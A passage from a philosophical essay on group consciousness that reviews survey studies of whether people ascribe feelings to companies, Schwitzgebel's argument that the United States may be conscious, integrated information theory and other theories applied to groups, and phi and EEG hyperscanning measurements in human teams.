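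Sytsma and Machery suggest instead that people may refuse to say that a company feels joy because it can't do what joyful people do, such as smile, laugh or cry. The enchanted chair in the story thinks, makes requests and complains when people carry them out badly, so it behaves much more like a person than a company does. The very low ratings for sentences about burritos and naps show that people recognise limits on what a company can do. Those low ratings don't show that the limits also explain the ratings for joy and pain, but Knobe and Prinz's design can't rule out that explanation.

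### Objections from context and from the members

Knobe and Prinz's two sentences about regret differ both in the word "feeling" and in whether they mention what the company regrets. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, separated these factors by using sentences in which McDonald's either "is upset" or "is feeling upset", each with and without "about the court's recent ruling". Matching sentences described an individual called Donald. The reported statistics imply that 29 people rated the sentences about groups and 32 rated those about individuals.

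The word "feeling" made no significant difference. Mentioning a context made sentences about groups sound much more natural but had no such effect on sentences about individuals. This seriously weakens Knobe and Prinz's argument from the word "feeling".

Arico's survey doesn't show that people think companies have experiences. Its sentences without the word "feeling" include "The battalion is in excruciating pain", which most philosophers would still take to be about experience. People may also have been rating familiar figures of speech. "Cisco Systems is feeling exhausted after a rough day on the Stock Exchange" could sound natural to someone certain that Cisco feels nothing.

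Another difficulty is that a sentence about a group may really be about its members. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) tested this possibility in *Thinking things and feeling things* by asking people to replace a group's name with a pronoun, as Reuter describes in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*. People were more likely to choose a plural pronoun when the sentence was about a mental state, and it made no difference whether the state was an experience or something like a belief. Someone who says "the company is upset" may therefore mean that the people in it are upset, rather than that they have a pooled experience or that the company has one of its own.

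Pronoun choice is only indirect evidence, since people can call a committee "they" while attributing a single decision to it. But it is a good reason not to treat the original ratings as opinions about a group as something more than its members.

These surveys are hard to interpret partly because of how people ordinarily use words for experiences. In a study Reuter reports, participants read about a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over, and 70.2 per cent said that during the battle he had pain but did not feel it. So when people accept that a battalion is in pain, they may not mean that it feels anything. In another of Sytsma and Machery's studies, people tended to say that a robot saw red (an average of 5.15 out of 7) but not that it felt pain (2.54). Philosophers usually count both seeing red and feeling pain as experiences. If most people don't group them together,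 their answers about companies may not express a view about phenomenal consciousness.

### Hong Kong respondents and recent studies

*What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian, 2010), named after Block's example, compared American respondents with students in Hong Kong, who answered in English. The Hong Kong students also showed the pattern Knobe and Prinz had found, but the gap between their ratings for groups and individuals was smaller than the Americans'. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the intuition against group experience is partly culture-specific.

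That conclusion seems fair if we stress "partly", since the difference was in the strength of the reaction. Students on courses taught in English may also not be typical of people in Hong Kong, let alone East Asia. Soyo_Kim (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, quotes a passage about earlier work by Kashima and colleagues, in which East Asian participants were more willing than Western ones to treat groups as agents. This may help explain the difference, though it bears more directly on beliefs and intentions than on experiences.

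*Collective Emotions* (Wu, Houlihan and colleagues, 2025) found even less difference between groups and individuals. The study recruited 150 people online and excluded four. Participants read about either a lawyer or a law firm that bought broad patents cheaply and used them to extract money from small organisations. Each participant then read six of fifteen continuations. In one, the lawyer or firm learned that a lawsuit had forced a charity to close, stopped making new claims and started giving money to food banks. After each continuation, participants rated how strongly the lawyer or firm experienced fifteen emotions, including guilt, pride and fear.

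The average ratings for the lawyer and the firm correlated at 0.97, and most were close to equal. People given a detailed story ascribed much the same emotions to a firm as to a person, which fits Arico's finding about context. Wu and colleagues point out that they used only one situation and didn't ask about bodily reactions such as turning pale, where a firm and a lawyer might differ more. Participants could answer "not at all", but they could not say whether the guilt belonged to the firm or to its lawyers.

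In *Attribution functionalism* (2026), Phelan argues that people ascribe experiences to a thing according to what it can do, and that having a body does not matter in itself. Based on two studies, he claims that experiments that seemed to show that bodies matter had also given the things with bodies more abilities. If he is right, people are probably reluctant to say that a company is in pain because of what they think companies can do, as Sytsma and Machery suspected.

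None of these surveys included a question about unity. Researchers could describe Anna and Ben's implants and ask people how many subjects there were. The answers would show whether ordinary people count subjects according to the unity test, but not whether any group has unified experiences.

### Intuition as evidence

These reactions may still have some value as evidence. Nobody has an instrument that detects experience, so every theory of consciousness has to start from judgements about particular cases, such as that people who are awake are conscious and stones are not. We rightly doubt a theory that gets many of these cases wrong. If we ignore the judgement that Block's nation feels nothing, we seem to need a reason to keep the judgement that stones feel nothing. The reaction is also fairly widespread, since it appeared among students in Pittsburgh and, more weakly, in Hong Kong.

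Huebner, whom List quotes, replies that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bones could be conscious. Block's answer to this kind of objection was that we know creatures with brains have experiences, because we are such creatures, and this knowledge overrides any difficulty in imagining it. We have no similar knowledge about the nation.

Block's answer explains why we can accept conscious brains without accepting a conscious nation. But he also concedes that our imagination misleads us in the one case we can check. When we think of a brain as billions of cells exchanging signals, it seems unable to feel anything, but it does. If people exchanging signals in the same pattern also seem unable to form a conscious group, that is therefore weak evidence that they don't. Our judgement that a stone feels nothing is more secure, because a stone has none of the behaviour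 or internal organisation that gives us reason to suspect experience in other things.

People's survey answers change with the context and the wording, which is a further reason for caution. Philosophers' intuitions can shift too. *What it might be like to be a group agent* observes that a few examples usually persuade people that a group can be aware of something, in the sense of having and using information. Common sense may also be inconsistent. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will find a theory of the mind that respects all of common sense, and he has argued elsewhere that materialists should think the United States is probably conscious.

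Block's example still poses some difficulty for functionalists. They cannot assume that a nation organised like a brain would be in pain, because the example calls that into question. They need independent evidence for their theory that is strong enough to justify a conclusion most people find very hard to believe.

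## What theories of consciousness say about groups

Block invented a nation organised like a brain to cast doubt on functionalism. Schwitzgebel argues in the opposite direction, starting from creatures that most of us would call conscious and moving to a real country. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) takes materialism to be the view that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised. It argues that if this view is right, the United States, considered as a scattered physical thing with people among its parts, probably has group-level experience, meaning a stream of experience in addition to those of its members.

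### From rabbits and aliens to the United States

The argument has five steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who talked and behaved much as we do would be conscious, however different their bodies were.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies in separate pieces, or have smaller conscious animals as parts, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
4. If a rabbit can be conscious, so can a scattered being that is no cleverer than a rabbit.
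5. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious, and has them to at least the same degree as a rabbit.

Schwitzgebel supports step 3 with two invented species. Sirian supersquids have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light. A supersquid can detach its tentacles and send them across the sea without slowing its thinking. Supersquids write philosophy about their experiences, which they report as a single, unified stream. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and think about ten times more slowly than we do. Their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. Antheads enjoy Shakespeare, although no individual insect knows who he is. A materialist who denied that these creatures were conscious would need a better reason than their strangeness.

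For step 5, Schwitzgebel starts with how much information people exchange. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in total. The United States has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. People spend most of their time looking at things that others have made or done. If we count only one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation as communication between people, we get 300 million × 100 million ÷ 300, which is also 100 trillion.

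This comparison is very rough. Schwitzgebel accepts that a computer download wouldn't be conscious, however much information it involved. The information also has to guide behaviour. He points out that the United States steers its army around mountains, watches for dangerous asteroids, counts its population and announces its position on foreign affairs. He thinks this behaviour is at least as intelligent as a small mammal's.

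David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, the objection that the United States' abilities may come mostly from those of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. If a creature were controlled by two little people who sat inside it and talked to each other, we might deny that the whole creature was conscious, because the two people would do nearly all the thinking. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then pass the result to the rest of the rabbit, yet we don't doubt that the rabbit is conscious. He adds that two people talking exchange far less information than 300 million do.

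Another objection is that consciousness may require very fast, synchronised activity, which brains have and countries don't. Schwitzgebel answers that we wouldn't deny consciousness to planet-sized aliens just because their signals took hours to arrive, if they otherwise behaved like us.

This answer shows how much of the argument depends on behaviour. We would have good reason to think the aliens were conscious because they would talk about their experiences without having learned to do so from us. We think rabbits are conscious mainly because their bodies and brains are like ours. The United States doesn't behave like the aliens and isn't built like a rabbit. Schwitzgebel tries to address this difference with squidbits, relatives of the supersquids that are about as clever as rabbits. But squidbits are built like supersquids, just as rabbits are built like us. No cleverer creature built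 like the United States has told us about its experiences.

A materialist could also avoid the conclusion by denying that rabbits are conscious, by holding that only neurons can produce consciousness, or by denying that anyone is conscious. Schwitzgebel finds each of these at least as hard to believe as a conscious country. He is unsure whether he has given a reason to believe the conclusion, a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that avoids it, or a reason to distrust general theories of consciousness. The challenge seems the most secure of the three, because the argument relies on nobody having found a good criterion that counts rabbits and aliens as conscious but not countries, and somebody might still find one.

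### Whether the United States would be one subject

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives us little reason to think that the United States is a single subject. Supersquids report a unified stream of experience, and the country does nothing comparable. There might be something it is like for the army to detect a mountain, and something it is like for another part of the government to track an asteroid, but nothing it is like to have both experiences together. By the unity test, the United States would then contain at least two group-level subjects, and perhaps would not be a subject itself.

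In *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2019) describes the radical view as holding that a country with N people has N + 1 streams of experience. He adds that this is right only if streams can be counted, which he doubts. The original argument also ends with the question of whether Exxon-Mobil or an aircraft carrier might be conscious. If the same criteria apply to a navy, a ship and its crew, there could be many overlapping group-level subjects, and we would need a further principle to decide which existed.

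### Kammerer's restriction on nested minds

Many people will want to reply that conscious beings can't be parts of other conscious beings. As Block's example of the traveller showed, a complete ban seems too strong, since a single tiny creature that took over the work of one neuron would make its host unconscious. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a more limited ban. Suppose that a whole is organised in a way that would normally give it a certain conscious state. It lacks that state if both of these conditions hold:

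- A: some part of the whole can do its job only by having conscious mental states about the whole.
- B: if no part did a job of this kind, the whole would lose the organisation that would otherwise have made it conscious.

The principle allows antheads to be conscious because their insects have no thoughts about the mammoth. It also allows the traveller to be conscious, since an ordinary neuron could do the tiny creature's job. But Americans have to think about the United States in order to vote, legislate or serve in its army, and the country would have no complex behaviour without those thoughts. Both conditions therefore hold, so by this principle the United States isn't conscious.

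The ban applies to particular states. If tiny creatures in a person's brain deliberately and continually made the person talk about a theorem too hard for any human to understand, Kammerer would say that the person had no conscious thoughts about the theorem but could still have other experiences as normal.

This would exclude most of the groups people have in mind when they ask about group consciousness. For example, judges have to think about what their court has decided, and directors have to think about what their company should do. The principle does allow experience in a group whose members don't know they belong to it, if the group has the right organisation. Kammerer accepts that we might all be part of such a group already.

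Kammerer supports the principle by appealing to simplicity. We don't think a puppet is conscious, because the puppeteer's mind explains everything it does. Similarly, we shouldn't attribute a mind to the United States if its citizens' minds explain its behaviour.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that Kammerer's principle still allows for his main claim, that some actual groups are probably conscious. He also doubts that Americans think about the object he means. They usually think about a government, a nation or a piece of land, whereas he means a scattered thing that might include people's computers and even the air between them.

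His most interesting objection concerns Leo, who handles video from part of an ocean trench for a group that is visually conscious of it. On Monday, Leo doesn't know that the group exists. He learns about it on Tuesday but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops working, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose part of its vision. His thoughts about the group now seem necessary for his work, so Kammerer's principle seems to imply that the group stops seeing that part of the trench. On Thursday, Leo feels better, and the group would see it again. The group receives the same information and behaves the same way throughout.

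Kammerer could reply that the job doesn't require thoughts about the group, since Leo managed without them on Monday. But Schwitzgebel argues that if we read "require" this strictly, no job meets condition A. Kammerer's own principle allows for beings that behave exactly like citizens but aren't conscious, because smaller conscious beings inside them do their thinking. Such beings could do any citizen's job without conscious thoughts about the country. Kammerer therefore needs an intermediate reading of "require", and he hasn't given one.

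Schwitzgebel also thinks that the appeal to simplicity proves too much, because we could in principle explain a conscious person's behaviour by describing their cells. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. For example, it is much simpler to say that an army landed on a particular beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital than to explain the landing by the motives of every soldier. Kammerer can answer the point about cells, because his principle concerns only explanations that mention other subjects' mental states. The puppet example gives that restriction some support, but one controller plans all of a puppet's movements, and no citizen controls the United States in this way.

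### Integrated information theory

Both of these philosophers argue without choosing a particular theory of consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed one such theory, called integrated information theory. According to this theory, how conscious a physical system is depends on a quantity called phi (Φ), which measures how much the system's parts depend on one another. In principle, we can calculate phi for a brain, a computer or a company.

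List explains phi using a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The system can be pictured as a set of switches, each on or off, with a rule that determines their next states from their present ones.

1. Divide the switches into two parts, A and B.
2. Keep the present state of A fixed and set the switches in B at random. Measure how uncertain this makes the next state of A, in bits, and average the result over the possible states of A.
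3. Do the same with A and B reversed, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system, and find the division with the smallest total relative to the size of its smaller part. The total for that division is phi.

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The following illustrative calculations use this simplified definition.

| System | Effect of the best division | Phi |
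|---|---|---|
| Two switches, each of which reverses its own state | Neither part affects the other | 0 |
| Two switches, each of which copies the other | One bit each way | 2 |
| 1,000 switches in a ring, each of which copies its left-hand neighbour | One bit each way between two halves of the ring | 2 |

The ring can grow without becoming more integrated, because cutting it in half breaks only two connections, however many switches it contains. Phi depends on the weakest place to divide a system, so a large population doesn't by itself make a country highly conscious.

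Two findings about the brain seem to support the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and its organisation suggests a much lower phi. When researchers stimulate a conscious person's cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is complex and spreads widely. When people lose consciousness, the response is either local or much more uniform. These findings suggest that integration matters for consciousness in human brains, but they don't show that every integrated system is conscious. Aaronson described a possible system that would do only mechanical arithmetic but have a very high phi.

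### When two subjects become one

Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when conscious systems would otherwise overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. Like exclusivity, which is about experiences rather than systems, the postulate prevents subjects from sharing experiences.

In a hypothetical case, two people each have a phi of 10, and engineers gradually connect their brains. The connections raise the pair's phi without changing either person's.

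| Phi of each person | Phi of the pair | What is conscious | Number of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Each person | 2 |
| 10 | 9.9 | Each person | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 | The pair | 1 |

The increase from 2 to 9.9 doesn't change the number of subjects, but the much smaller increase from 9.9 to 10.1 ends two subjects and creates one. The two people's bodies might go on talking and walking around as before, but there would no longer be anything it was like to be either person.

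On this theory, Anna and Ben could not remain subjects while the pair had an experience that contained both of theirs, and three judges could not remain subjects within a conscious court. The sufficiency claim is therefore true on the theory, but only because of the exclusion postulate. Without that postulate, the pair would already have a little experience of its own when its phi was 2, so there would be at least three subjects from the start, and probably many more, since parts of each brain also have some phi.

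Schwitzgebel thinks the postulate has absurd consequences. A very large election with enough separate questions on the ballot might integrate more information than any voter's brain. If it did, there would be an exact point at which one more postal vote made every voter unconscious, without anybody noticing.

Tononi has defended the postulate on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we shouldn't assume more conscious beings than we need. Schwitzgebel replies that simplicity is a strange reason to exclude conscious beings when the theory already attributes a tiny amount of consciousness to a photodiode. Tononi and Christof Koch have also argued that every experience is definite, with exactly the content it has and no more or less. In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, the philosopher Max Kramer accepts this but denies that it supports the postulate. Kramer argues that each person watching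 a scene has a definite experience of it, and that a group they belonged to could have another definite experience. This seems right, because we can't infer how many experiences there are from the fact that each one is definite.

### Split-brain patients and the 2025 tests

In an abstract for a 2026 Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, Koch applies the exclusion postulate to split-brain surgery, which is like the case of the two people in reverse. As the surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, the phi of the whole cortex falls. At some point, cutting a few more fibres takes it below the phi of one of the hemispheres, and one mind divides into two. Koch claims that the German patients support this prediction, because those with complete cuts show signs of disconnection, while BT, whose cut was partial, does not.

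The results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Koch's abstract reports no measurement of phi in any of these patients, so we don't know whether BT is above the supposed threshold or the others are below it. A theory on which consciousness depends on sharing information widely would also predict one mind when the hemispheres communicate well and perhaps two when they don't. To test the distinctive part of Koch's prediction, researchers would need to look for a sudden change in experience when one phi overtakes another. They would also have to settle whether even a complete cut creates two minds, which de Haan disputes.

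In 2025, a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a comparison of integrated information theory and global workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted. The researchers showed pictures to 256 people and recorded their brain activity using three methods. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when a picture disappeared, which was mostly missing. Each theory also made some successful predictions, so the results didn't clearly favour either. The experiments tested predictions about where and when activity occurs in a healthy brain. They didn't test the exclusion postulate, so they have almost no bearing on what it implies for groups.

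### Whether any group is integrated enough

List uses integrated information theory to argue that group agents have little or no experience. Phi is low if a system has a weak place to divide it, and List gives three reasons for thinking that most organisations do:

- Large organisations consist of units that mostly work by themselves, such as the departments of a company.
- A board of directors would still function fairly well if a random process replaced one of its members, because the others would respond sensibly and the procedures would limit the damage.
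- Most of the information processing in a group takes place inside its members' heads and not between them.

List concludes that the phi of a typical organisation is probably above zero but far below that of a mouse. Schwitzgebel had suggested that the theory supports the view that the United States is conscious, but List thinks he was relying on an informal idea of integration. The exclusion postulate gives List a further reason to doubt that groups are conscious, since each member's brain almost certainly has a higher phi than the group.

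Kramer replies that List's reasons apply to some groups better than others. The staff of a company's press office may not care what its personnel department is doing, but the soldiers in a platoon continually tell one another about the enemy and their supplies. If a random process replaced one player in a doubles match, the other would have to play completely differently. Partners in long-term couples often rely on each other to remember things, so neither has all the information the couple has. Kramer thinks we should look at the information relevant to the group's task, much of which passes between the members.

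But phi, as List defines it, measures how much the physical parts of a system depend on one another, whether or not that dependence relates to a task. If we treat all the neurons of both tennis players as one system, one way to divide it is between the two players. However well they play together, far less information passes between them than between the two halves of either brain, so this division keeps the pair's phi low.

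We could instead treat each player as a single component that can be in one of four places on the court. The uncertainty in each direction would then be at most two bits, and phi would be at most four bits. The pair might be highly integrated for such a simple system, but four bits is very little experience if phi is the right measure. Kramer's examples therefore show that some groups are much more integrated than a typical company, but not that any of them comes close to an animal's brain. Researchers have tried to estimate phi in real working groups, which is a better way to settle the matter than arguing from examples.

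Kramer also has to reject the exclusion postulate, because otherwise a platoon could be conscious only if its soldiers were not. He accepts that this raises the problem of how several points of view could combine into one. The group experiences he imagines would be unlike ours. A platoon might see and hear in a single stream of experience but have no sense of touch. A company would be conscious only while its employees were working together, so the number of subjects in an office building could change during the day.

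### Workspaces and higher-order states

Under global workspace theory, a group would need a central exchange to be conscious. The exchange would collect information from the group's specialised parts and send the results to the whole group. List thinks a group could meet this requirement. For example, a company might hold a daily meeting that received reports from every department and passed its conclusions back to all of them.

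An email to every employee would be a less convincing example, because it makes the same information available in many separate minds, each with its own workspace. The company would also need to combine and use the information as a company. A large organisation might have several partly overlapping exchanges, which would make its subjects hard to count.

List's main worry is that a workspace might explain only access. We can understand why the contents of the meeting are available to every department without understanding why the company would experience them. Chalmers has argued that the same worry applies to brains, so it gives us no special reason to deny experience to groups. But we already know that creatures with brains have experiences, whereas the theory would be our only reason to think that a company has any.

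According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system that has it also represents itself as having it, or could readily do so. For example, a company might forecast that its sales will rise, and then record in a review that its forecasts have been too optimistic. This would meet the condition only if the review counts as the company's representation of its own belief. An employee's private thought that "we are too optimistic" would not be enough, because it is the employee's representation of the company. List sees no obstacle to organising a group in the required way, and Schwitzgebel thinks that if the United States has ordinary mental states, it probably represents them too.

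List is more doubtful about higher-order theories themselves, since many animals that seem conscious may be unable to represent their own mental states. The theories would also need some addition before we could use them to count the subjects in a group. If one committee reviewed the company's forecasts and another reviewed its aims, both kinds of state might count as conscious without being unified.

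### Belief without experience

Philip Pettit, who wrote a book on group agency with List, discusses a milder kind of group consciousness in *Consciousness Incorporated* (2018). In an example adapted from Schwitzgebel's post on that article, three judges have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the breach caused a loss.

| | Valid contract | Breach | Loss |
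|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Court, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No judge accepts all three claims, but the court can adopt them all and act on them. Pettit says a group can be "coaware" of such a view, which seems to mean that the group can access and use it. He sets phenomenal consciousness aside. He thinks a group relates to its members roughly as a statue relates to its molecules, so it is not mysterious.

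Schwitzgebel asks why we should call the court's view conscious. If the reason is just that the judges consciously accept parts of it, then only individuals have experiences, and Pettit's account is a rule for attributing some of their thoughts to the court. If there is something it is like for the court to accept all three claims, Pettit's position is much more radical. The first reading seems closer to what Pettit intends. On that reading, the court is a clear example of access unity without phenomenal unity, since it can use the three claims together although nobody experiences accepting them all.

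Pettit and List think that a group can have beliefs without having experiences. Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue that this is impossible.

1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. You take something to be true only if you are disposed to judge consciously that it is.
3. So a group with no consciousness has no beliefs.

A belief doesn't have to be conscious all the time, since we keep most of our beliefs while we sleep. The argument requires only a disposition to make the conscious judgement.

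One reply is that the judgement need only be conscious in the sense of being available for reasoning and report, and groups can make a judgement available in this way. Overgaard and Salice answer that the argument is about phenomenal consciousness, and that a being without it probably couldn't have conscious access either. Someone who thinks that a company's files and procedures give it real access to information will reject this second claim. Others might accept that belief requires phenomenal consciousness but be more confident that companies have beliefs than that they lack experiences. They might then conclude that companies are conscious.

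List can avoid much of the dispute because his definition of an agent requires only states that function as beliefs. Overgaard and Salice deny that groups believe things in the same sense as people do, but they don't deny that groups have states similar to beliefs. A state that merely functions as a belief is enough to explain how a company behaves, but it gives us no reason to think that the company has experiences we could apply the unity test to.

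The disagreement has practical consequences. List holds that an oil company should be responsible for its spills even if it feels nothing, but should have rights only when those rights serve the interests of individuals. Kramer reports an argument by Baddorf that a group without consciousness has no mind and so can't be accountable. If Baddorf is right, a company that feels nothing might still have to pay for a spill, but we couldn't properly blame it.

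### Ant colonies

Most of the groups in these arguments consist of people, whose own intelligence makes it hard to tell what the group contributes. In *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness* (2021), Daniel Friedman and Eirik Søvik suggest using ant colonies to compare theories. No theory of consciousness is yet trusted enough to settle whether a colony is conscious, so they propose asking what each theory implies about a colony and what this tells us about the theory.

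An ant colony can find food and defend its nest without any ant directing the work. Chalmers objects that the thoughts of its members can explain what the United States does, but a colony's behaviour is harder to explain that way. Kammerer's principle would probably not exclude a conscious colony either, since ants presumably don't need conscious thoughts about the colony to do their jobs. Schwitzgebel's antheads meet the same conditions, but he stipulated that they behave like people and can discuss Shakespeare. Real colonies don't behave like that, so we have much less reason to think they are conscious.

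Applying integrated information theory to an ant colony requires comparing the colony's phi with the phi of each ant's brain. Ants affect one another by touch and by leaving chemicals for others to follow, and these signals are slow compared with the activity of neurons. If each ant's brain had a higher phi than the colony, the exclusion postulate would imply that every ant is a subject and the colony is not.

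Global workspace theory would require an exchange that makes information available throughout the ant colony. A network in which each ant affects only those nearby might not be enough, even if news of food eventually reached the whole nest. Higher-order theories would require the colony to represent its own states. A colony that sends more ants towards food may be responding to the food without representing anything about itself.

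These results depend on facts about particular species and on how we interpret each theory, but they show that theories can disagree about the same colony. Biologists can find out how much integration or information-sharing a colony has by removing ants, blocking trails or dividing a nest, which they could hardly do to a country. But they can't check whether the colony is conscious by asking it. If a theory implies that a colony is conscious, some people will count this as a discovery and others as a reason to reject the theory.

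## Measurements of integration and shared feeling in groups

Human groups are easier to investigate than ant colonies because their members can say what they feel. Researchers can also record who speaks when, and the activity of several brains at once. These recordings show how much people influence or resemble one another. We need further assumptions to conclude that their experiences are unified, or that the group has an experience of its own.

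### Phi in working groups

List used examples to argue that most organisations have a low phi, the measure of integration in integrated information theory. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, estimated phi from records of real groups. Their first study used 68 groups of four people, who had worked together on tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick and solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Some groups talked face to face, and others could only type messages. For the groups that talked, the calculation went like this:

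1. Record each person with a separate microphone, and divide the recording into steps of 200 milliseconds.
2. At each step, write 1 for anyone who is speaking and 0 for anyone who is silent. The group's state is then a row of four digits, such as 0100.
3. Measure how much the group's state tells us about its state two seconds later.
4. Divide the group into the two most independent parts, and measure how much each part's state tells us about that same part two seconds later.
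5. Subtract both results in step 4 from the result in step 3.

If X is the whole group and A and B are the two parts, then:

Φ = I(X before; X now) − I(A before; A now) − I(B before; B now)

Here, I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Engel and Malone chose a delay of two seconds because average phi peaked at about that point, which is roughly how long people take to hear a remark and respond.

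If each of two people speaks exactly when the other was speaking two seconds earlier, and all four combinations of speech and silence are equally common, phi is 2, as it was for the two switches that copy each other.

The formula can also give a negative value, although phi as the theory defines it can't be negative. If the two people strictly take turns, swapping every two seconds, the pair's past gives one bit of information about its present, but each person's past also gives one bit about that person's present, so the formula gives −1. Engel and Malone acknowledge that later work found limitations in the versions of phi they used.

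Phi correlated with the groups' collective intelligence, a score that summarises how well each group did across all the tasks. The correlation was 0.37, so phi accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Without one extreme group, the correlation fell to 0.29.

In their second study, Engel and Malone examined the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles, treating everyone who edited an article as a group. Groups that produced better articles tended to have higher phi, even after allowing for the number of editors and how often they edited. The third study used one-minute samples of traffic on one internet link, taken about twice a year. Phi rose over six years when the researchers chose machines by following the connections between them, but not when they chose machines at random. In about two-thirds of the internet calculations, the method at first gave an impossible value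 or none, so they removed the machines whose activity varied least and recalculated.

Phi may therefore be an easy way to predict how well a group will work together, though Engel and Malone point out that simpler measures might work as well. The findings are not evidence that any of these groups was conscious. The calculation for the work groups used only who was speaking or typing, and would have given the same result if people had spoken nonsense with the same timing. Four people who are each either speaking or silent have only 16 possible states, so no measure of this kind could exceed four bits. The theory concerns the detailed physical workings of a system, including what it would do in states that never occur. Its exclusion postulate also implies that a group is conscious only if its phi is higher than that of any member's brain, and nobody measured the phi of the members' brains.

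In the abstract of their 2017 preprint, Engel and Malone asked when it might be useful to regard groups as having "a kind of consciousness". They left this question out of the published paper's abstract, and wrote in the paper that, according to neuroscientists, the complexity that phi measures is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

These studies are indirectly relevant to access unity, since people who respond to one another have more opportunity to combine what they know. They would be relevant to group-level experience only if integrated information theory were true and the estimates were much closer to what the theory requires. They aren't relevant to pooled experience, because the calculations don't include anything about what members experience.

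### Recording several brains at once

Hyperscanning means recording the brain activity of two or more people at once, usually while they interact. Many studies use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical rhythms. Researchers often look for inter-brain synchrony, a steady relationship between the rhythms of two brains. One common measure, the phase-locking value, is 1 if one rhythm stays the same fraction of a cycle ahead of the other, and close to 0 if the gap between them varies at random.

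Two brains can appear synchronised without affecting each other. Suppose one person's brain has a rhythm of 10 cycles a second and a stranger's has one of 10.1. Over one second, the gap between the rhythms changes by only a tenth of a cycle, and the phase-locking value is about 0.98. Over ten seconds, the gap goes through a whole cycle and the value falls to 0. *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies* (Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) showed that routine choices in the analysis can distort the results.

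The usual safeguard is to compare real pairs with pseudo-pairs, each consisting of two people who did the same task with different partners. If pseudo-pairs are as synchronised as real ones, the task explains the synchrony. In *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, Burgess (2013) combined recordings of people recorded alone and found apparent links between their brains. These links appeared because people's brain rhythms change in similar ways under similar conditions.

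In one of the better-controlled experiments, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025, *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment*) showed 16 patterns to 24 pairs of people. The patterns differed in shape, contrast, line thickness and whether the lines were wavy. Each pair agreed on two of these features and used them to sort the patterns into four groups. The partners then sat back to back and categorised the patterns separately as they flashed on identical screens.

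Moerel and colleagues measured how differently each person's brain responded to the two patterns in each of 120 pairs. They then compared these measurements between partners to see whether their brains distinguished the patterns in similar ways. This method can detect such similarity even if the partners' brain rhythms are unrelated.

From 45 to 180 milliseconds after a pattern appeared, real pairs were no more alike than pseudo-pairs who had seen the same patterns in the same order, so this early similarity came from looking at the same thing. Real pairs were more alike than the pseudo-pairs at several points between 185 and 425 milliseconds. To test whether this was just because partners used the same rules, the researchers made new pseudo-pairs from people who had independently chosen the same features, and real pairs were still more alike. The extra similarity did not appear in another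 task that used the same patterns but didn't require sorting.

These results are good evidence that working together changed how the partners processed what they saw, but not that their brains were exchanging information at the time, since they sat back to back and didn't talk during the trials. They had received feedback as a pair and could discuss the task during 19 breaks, so they had probably learned to approach it in a similar way. Even if their experiences had been exactly alike, they might not have been unified, just as two people in different cities can have identical headaches without having a unified experience.

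Pseudo-pairs can't rule out every alternative explanation. If real partners move or smile at the same moments, their brain activity may match for that reason alone. Hamilton and Konvalinka argued in 2026 that similar behaviour probably explains much of the reported synchrony. In *Reply to Hamilton and Konvalinka* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues agree that behaviour contributes, but point out that their measure distinguished people memorising together from people memorising separately, although both saw the same things. However, people who are cooperating may also pay attention to different things or try harder, which would change each brain's activity without any special link between the brains. *Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling* (2025) adds that people's breathing or heartbeats can synchronise and affect the recordings.

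In their review *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony*, Varlet and Richardson (2026) recommend studying what information passes between people and how each person uses it. They describe an experiment with a musical device that separates the sounds people make from the movements that produce them. How closely each person's brain followed the music predicted the participants' coordination and sense of acting together better than synchrony between their brains did.

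Hyperscanning can help explain how people come to act on the same information, which is relevant to access unity. It doesn't detect pooled experience, because all the patterns found so far could occur in people whose experiences are entirely separate. It has even less bearing on group-level experience, unless we already have a theory of which patterns across several brains would produce it.

### Whether synchrony could extend consciousness

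Valencia and Froese (2020) argue in *What binds us?* that during close social interaction, the physical basis of one person's consciousness might include activity in another person's brain.

1. Many neuroscientists think that a person's consciousness depends on synchronised activity across the brain.
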